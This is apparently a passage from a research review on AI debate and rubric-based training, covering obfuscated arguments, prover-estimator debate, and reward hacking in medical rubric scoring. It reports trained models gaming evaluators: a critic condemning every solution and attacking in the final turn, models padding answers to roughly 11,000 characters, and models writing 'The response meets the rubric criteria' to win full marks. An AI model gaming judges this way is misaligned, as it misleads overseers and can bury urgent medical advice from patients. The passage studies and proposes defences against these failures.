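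Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in the paper's experiments, since the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. Narrowing a dispute over many exchanges may therefore be unnecessary when a critic can name the flaw immediately, as it usually can with irrelevant detail. Extra rounds seem more useful when researchers optimise answers to win the judge's approval. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that extra rounds made AI judges harder to exploit. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic helped when they deliberately weakened the judge.

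Critics can also mislead a judge with uninformative text. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate, but the judge, a weaker model, rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms. In debates with an extra round, it agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

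Criticism that is about equally likely to appear whether the solution is right or wrong provides almost no evidence either way, so it should not have changed the judge's verdict. That it did is fairly direct evidence that uninformative text can mislead a judge even in a debate. But the criticism claimed that the solution was wrong, which padding usually doesn't do, and the results come from a single set of training runs.

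AI judges did not reliably benefit from debate in Carro and colleagues' 2026 trial either. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant. It fell from 72% to 48% for the small model Gemma 3 4B.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent who understands the subject can usually point out an irrelevant detail. Obfuscated arguments, which Barnes described in 2020, are harder to counter. A dishonest system supports a false claim with so many difficult steps that its opponent cannot find the mistake, even though both systems may know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that such arguments appeared in Barnes's experiments, which were not designed to produce them.

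Suppose a dishonest system makes an argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. An opponent who has to challenge one step without knowing which is false has a 1% chance of choosing correctly. Padding can make the problem worse. If the system adds 900 irrelevant steps, an opponent who recognises them can ignore them, but one who doesn't has to search 1,000 steps instead of 100.

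Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. It works as follows.

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim, until it reaches one that a person can judge.

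In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99% without having to find the false one. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. To win, the prover has to show where an estimate is wrong, which it cannot reliably do if it doesn't know where the mistake is either.

The estimator could use the same method against a sound argument with 100 necessary steps. An honest prover could object that each probability should be 100%, but the error in any one estimate is tiny. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest prover can win to stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the conclusion. Unstable arguments lose even when they are sound, because the procedure cannot distinguish them from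 obfuscated ones. Changing the probability of an irrelevant claim does not affect the conclusion, so irrelevant claims do not make an argument unstable.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used the probability of each smaller claim given the others, and the corrected one uses the probability of each claim by itself. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, but not for every individual question.

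In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to follow this procedure on reading questions, but this did not produce truthful debates. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training. However, both roles used a model with only one billion parameters, which sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training, so a more capable model might do better.

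*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler procedure for the same class of arguments. One system breaks its claim into smaller claims. Its opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims or picks one of them for further debate. In the paper's example, a claim is true if a majority of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it.

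Suppose there are 99 papers and the first system says that 66 support its claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. An opponent that checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error, and ten such checks would find one about 94% of the time. If the first system says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion. The opponent might have to check all 50 to find it, so the procedure lets the opponent win by pointing out this sensitivity.

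Honesty is guaranteed to be each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that any procedure that needs substantially fewer checks than theirs must use more information about how people make their judgments. They have not yet tested their procedure with AI systems.

The example also suggests a way to deal with irrelevant evidence. Each smaller claim is that a paper is correct and supports the conclusion. Citing an irrelevant paper therefore makes the claim false, and the opponent can expose it like any other error. In an ordinary explanation, however, the writer can mention a fact without claiming that it supports the answer.

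### Irrelevant content in debaters' speeches

No report of the trials described so far mentions counting irrelevant statements in debaters' speeches or telling debaters to add them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closer by comparing the relevance of debaters' arguments in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They had four language models debate moral and other subjective questions in turns of about 200 words. Another model then compared arguments that the same debater had made for opposite positions.

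Debaters' arguments received higher ratings, particularly for clarity and relevance, when they defended positions they had previously rejected, but they won more often when they defended positions they had previously endorsed. The more relevant argument was therefore not always the more persuasive one. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether less relevant arguments led the judge to make mistakes.

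In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates containing arguments designed to exploit known biases, and explained their verdicts. Those who relied on physical or other concrete evidence were more accurate, although the numbers were small. Judges who mentioned that an argument seemed designed to exploit a bias were no more accurate than the rest, and nothing that judges based their verdicts on protected them from the biases. Debaters can exploit a bias with relevant claims as well as irrelevant ones, so this result does not show the effect of irrelevant detail alone. Still, it suggests that judges may need more than an opponent's warning that a detail is irrelevant.

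## Whether scoring rubrics resist irrelevant detail

A rubric guides an evaluator more than a warning does, because it lists in advance what a good answer should contain. The evaluator checks each criterion separately and combines the results into a score. For the question about the hottest planet, a rubric might give five points for naming Venus, three for explaining that its atmosphere traps heat, and two for comparing its temperature with Mercury's. An answer that names Mercury scores zero whether or not it mentions the planet's 88-day orbit.

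Research on dilution suggests why scoring rubrics might reduce the effect of irrelevant detail. In Kemmelmeier's experiments, irrelevant facts stopped affecting judgments only when participants removed them first. A rubric could have much the same effect, since someone checking whether an answer names Venus can disregard the rest. It also shifts the need for expertise to the person who writes the criteria, because a novice can make that check even if they couldn't pick out the irrelevant sentences in an explanation.

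However, rubrics usually don't deduct points for irrelevant detail. Without a penalty, a rubric does not discourage a model from including it. Rubrics also need precise criteria to keep irrelevant detail from earning points. If the rubric gave two points for "relevant facts about the planet", the 88-day orbit might well earn them.

### Evidence from human marking

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, found that length influenced even highly trained raters marking writing in English as a foreign language. The effect went beyond what the writers' language proficiency could explain. Researchers disagree about whether length is part of writing skill or a source of bias, and a learner who can write more in a foreign language may really be better at it.

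An experiment on a different kind of irrelevant information supports rubrics more directly. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* describes how teachers marked two identical pieces of second-grade writing, one presented as the work of a Black student. The child's race was therefore no evidence of the writing's quality. The experiment compared a vague scale with a rubric, and the article recommends standard rubrics to reduce the effect of racial bias on marks.

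A rubric can probably exclude information like the child's race more easily than it can exclude padding. No criterion mentions race, so the marker can apply the rubric without thinking about it. But the marker has to read an irrelevant sentence in the text, and it may look as if it meets a criterion. In research on hiring, formulas that combine separate scores have outperformed overall impressions, but this research doesn't show whether separate scoring resists padding either.

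### How criteria become a score

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models on questions that have no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice. An automated judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the training reward is usually a weighted sum:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here, s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. In some versions, a total below 0 counts as 0.

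*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some criteria from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one conversation, a person whose neck is sore from looking down at a phone asks how to fix their posture. An answer earns nine points for direct instructions on posture and relieving the strain, and six for advice to text less and call more. It loses five points for not advising the person to seek professional help if certain symptoms appear or get worse.

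If these were the only three criteria, an answer with excellent advice on posture and nothing else would score (9 − 5) ÷ 15, or 0.27. An answer that recommended phone calls and included the warning, but had no advice on posture, would score higher, at 6 ÷ 15, or 0.40, even though it didn't address the question.

An alternative is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. Suppose a parent asks about a sick baby, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, five about whether the baby needs emergency care and five about care at home. Answer A meets all of the first group and none of the second. Answer B misses one criterion in each group, and the one it misses in the first is the critical one, telling the parent to go to hospital.

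| Answer | Emergency care | Care at home | Criteria added up | Only complete groups count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. With simple addition, meeting one more criterion always adds 0.1. With grouping, the expected gain is 0.5 times the probability that the answer meets the other four criteria in the same group. If the answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of those four, the expected gain is 0.03, and if the chance is 90%, it is 0.33. A model therefore gains little from meeting easy criteria in a group that it usually fails.

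The disadvantage is that an answer meeting four criteria in a group scores no better than one meeting none, even if the missing criterion is trivial. Grouping also does not by itself discourage padding, because adding a paragraph about the history of the thermometer would leave all four scores in the table unchanged.

### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with the usual weighted sum. They then used a different automated judge to measure coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed rubric, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

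Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one that the referral should not be buried in text. In another answer, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

Two automated judges that compared pairs of answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. One chose them in about 66% of the comparisons with a clear winner, and the other in 94%. So the decline is not simply due to the choice of physicians' criteria.

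To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. The table gives the change in reward, in points out of 100. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so differences of that size mean little.

| Edit | Criteria added up | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
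| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

If the effects add, an answer could lose its most important advice, name one extra item and still score about six points higher. Naming an item without discussing it is close to padding, since it does little for the patient. But the item was on the rubric, so the added text was relevant to the score, and some of it may have been useful.

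The researchers then trained the model with other versions of the reward. A failure clause is a sentence describing something that makes an answer fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added up, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
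| Added up, with more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be complete | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score for the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness. The model apparently wrote less without changing what it prioritized. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. Rewriting the groups and adding failure clauses recovered slightly more, but the extra two points could be due to chance because each version had three training runs.

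Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked just as well, so complete groups are not essential. None of the versions that helped awarded points for a criterion on its own.

None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. Even with failure clauses, the answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because the model could still gain points by adding material for another group. Part of the gap may be justified, since the untrained model's cautious answers missed most of the criteria in the detailed rubrics.

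The effect also varied by subject. In a smaller comparison, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16 in creative and other writing. The researchers could not explain the improvement.

### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that rubric training could raise scores while making answers worse. (Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak automated judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models checked the judges' decisions.

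At regular intervals, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied. They counted the credit as wrong only if all three checking models rejected it, so the true rates of wrong credit may be higher.

| Training judge | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

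About a fifth of the mistakes came from accepting text on the right topic that did not make the required point. An automated judge can therefore reward on-topic but irrelevant detail even when it uses a rubric, which the simple case for rubrics overlooks. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but they were of similar kinds.

Using a stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

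The drop in relevance is some of the most direct evidence that training can make answers less relevant, but the judges rated whole answers and did not count irrelevant sentences. The trained model's answers also contained more false claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues blame missing criteria. They classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but they would struggle to list every way it could be misleading or long-winded. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence-of-fault criteria it satisfied fell slightly.

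*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to additive scoring instead. The grouping experiment is good evidence that additive scoring matters, because it changed only how the criteria were combined. By contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation and left it to later work to test whether adding penalties would help.

But missing criteria could still be a second cause, since the grouping experiment left about two thirds of the loss in place. The failure clauses are in effect new criteria about what to avoid, and a judge who gives one overall score can mark an answer down for faults outside the rubric. In science, keeping the criteria's wording and changing only how the judge combined them recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so what the criteria require clearly matters there too.

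The two explanations are compatible. Padding doesn't lower the score if no criterion penalises it, and even if one does, a model can make up the lost points on easier criteria when the scores are added together. A rubric that reliably discouraged padding would probably need both a penalty and a way to stop other criteria from offsetting it.

### Changing the criteria during or before training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. A model that opens every answer with a list of bullet points can satisfy "well organised" every time, but it gains nothing from this when that criterion is left out. All answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria at a given step, so their scores remain comparable.

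The researchers used a weaker judge for training and checked the results with a stronger one. For an 8-billion-parameter model in science, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 50.4 with the full rubric and 57.4 with about half of the criteria left out. In medicine, the scores were 28.2 and 30.1. Leaving out criteria slowed the decline in scores but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

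Near-duplicate criteria weaken this remedy. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement is removed completely only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and removing them together. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers worked less well than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it increased the reward for the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

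A rubric's author can also look for loopholes before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one AI system write a bad answer that met every criterion and another revise the rubric to catch it. In their example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the revision adds a check on the location.

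After several rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, about three points more than the best competing method. Models trained with them did best in 13 of 15 comparisons and led on every measure that adjusted for length or style. The rubrics had barely more criteria than before, so the improvement came from better criteria.

This method might be less effective against harmless-looking padding. It revises a rubric only when a second judge agrees that the fault substantially reduces the answer's quality. Placing Paris in Asia would probably qualify, but adding that the Seine runs through the city probably wouldn't.

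Another approach is to balance the criteria. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted a chat rubric's criteria into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. As the total score rose, scores on the conciseness criteria fell. The researchers traced this to answers that listed irrelevant or redundant content to satisfy more criteria.

They then compared each answer with others to the same question, separately on each dimension, and gave the dimensions equal influence. Late in training, this method averaged 72.5 on a chat benchmark, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary sum, and the final answers were 13% shorter. Averaging the raw scores for the five dimensions gave 64.8, worse than the ordinary sum. The dimensions still had unequal influence, because those on which scores varied widely dominated the total.

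### Requiring evidence for each point

Some models learn to produce answers that claim to meet the criteria without doing so. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained it to raise its rubric score. When a science question asked for a derivation, the model wrote that it had presented one and that "The response meets the rubric criteria", and the judge gave it full marks. By the end of training, a search for such phrases flagged 75% of the model's answers.

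Like the fake verdicts in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, these claims are almost no evidence that the answer is any good.

The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers. They told it to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as satisfied. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422. Rejecting credits with missing or inadequate quotations lowered it further, to 0.404.

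The regrading combined the instruction with the requirement to quote, so it is unclear which had more effect. The regrading also took place after training, and a model trained against the stricter judge might learn other ways to satisfy it.

Quoting from an answer helps a judge catch empty claims more than it helps catch padding. If a criterion is so vague that a sentence about Mercury's orbit satisfies it, the judge can quote that sentence. The larger model also wrote complete answers for a separate model, without being told to maximise the score. That separate model also learned to write outlines, such as "Discuss the performance implications", instead of the discussion itself. Regrading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

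### Penalties for length

Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion, as *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. HealthBench Professional, a later version based on clinicians' conversations with AI, therefore adjusts each score for length:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

With the benchmark's value of c, every 500 characters above 2,000 lowers the score by 1.47 points out of 100. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

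Adjusting for length can change scores substantially. In *MeditronFO* (2026), medical training raised one model's score on the original HealthBench by 10.0 points, but its average answer also grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. With the same rate of adjustment, the gain was 4.6 points. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a steeper rate for the hardest HealthBench questions, 3.92 points per 500 characters. This lowers KMed-31B's score by roughly 16 points because its answers average about 4,100 characters, and raises GPT-5.6 Sol's by about two because its answers average 1,700.

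A penalty like this lowers the score for padding even when no criterion mentions it, but it works less well on filler that earns points. If a rubric has 20 equal criteria, each is worth five points, so a 500-character paragraph that satisfies one of them still brings a net gain of about 3.5 points. This may partly explain why halving the maximum length improved appropriateness so little in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where every version of the training also deducted reward for very long answers.

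Penalties can also encourage a model to leave out useful content. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out required content. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68. The developers told the system to cut filler but never doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. The score improved, but under the benchmark's length penalty, that reduction would add about 4.7 points even if the content were no better.

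No single adjustment can separate length from content. For the clinical reasoning benchmark, researchers asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers and used the results to estimate how much length affected scores. Asking for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so the estimate combines the two effects. The researchers also applied the estimate to all ten models they tested, and they warn that the adjusted scores therefore do not remove the influence of length.

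### Automated scorers and human ones

Automated judges scored the answers in all of these training experiments, even where physicians had written the criteria. The judge that measured appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Its agreement was as high as theirs on emergency referrals but lower on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

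This makes the measured decline in appropriateness more credible, but it doesn't show whether a rubric would protect a human evaluator from padding. A person would be unlikely to give full marks to an answer containing nothing but claims of its own success. But checking 30 criteria against a 10,000-character answer is slow, and a tired evaluator may start to give credit for any sentence on the right topic, much as the weak automated judge did.
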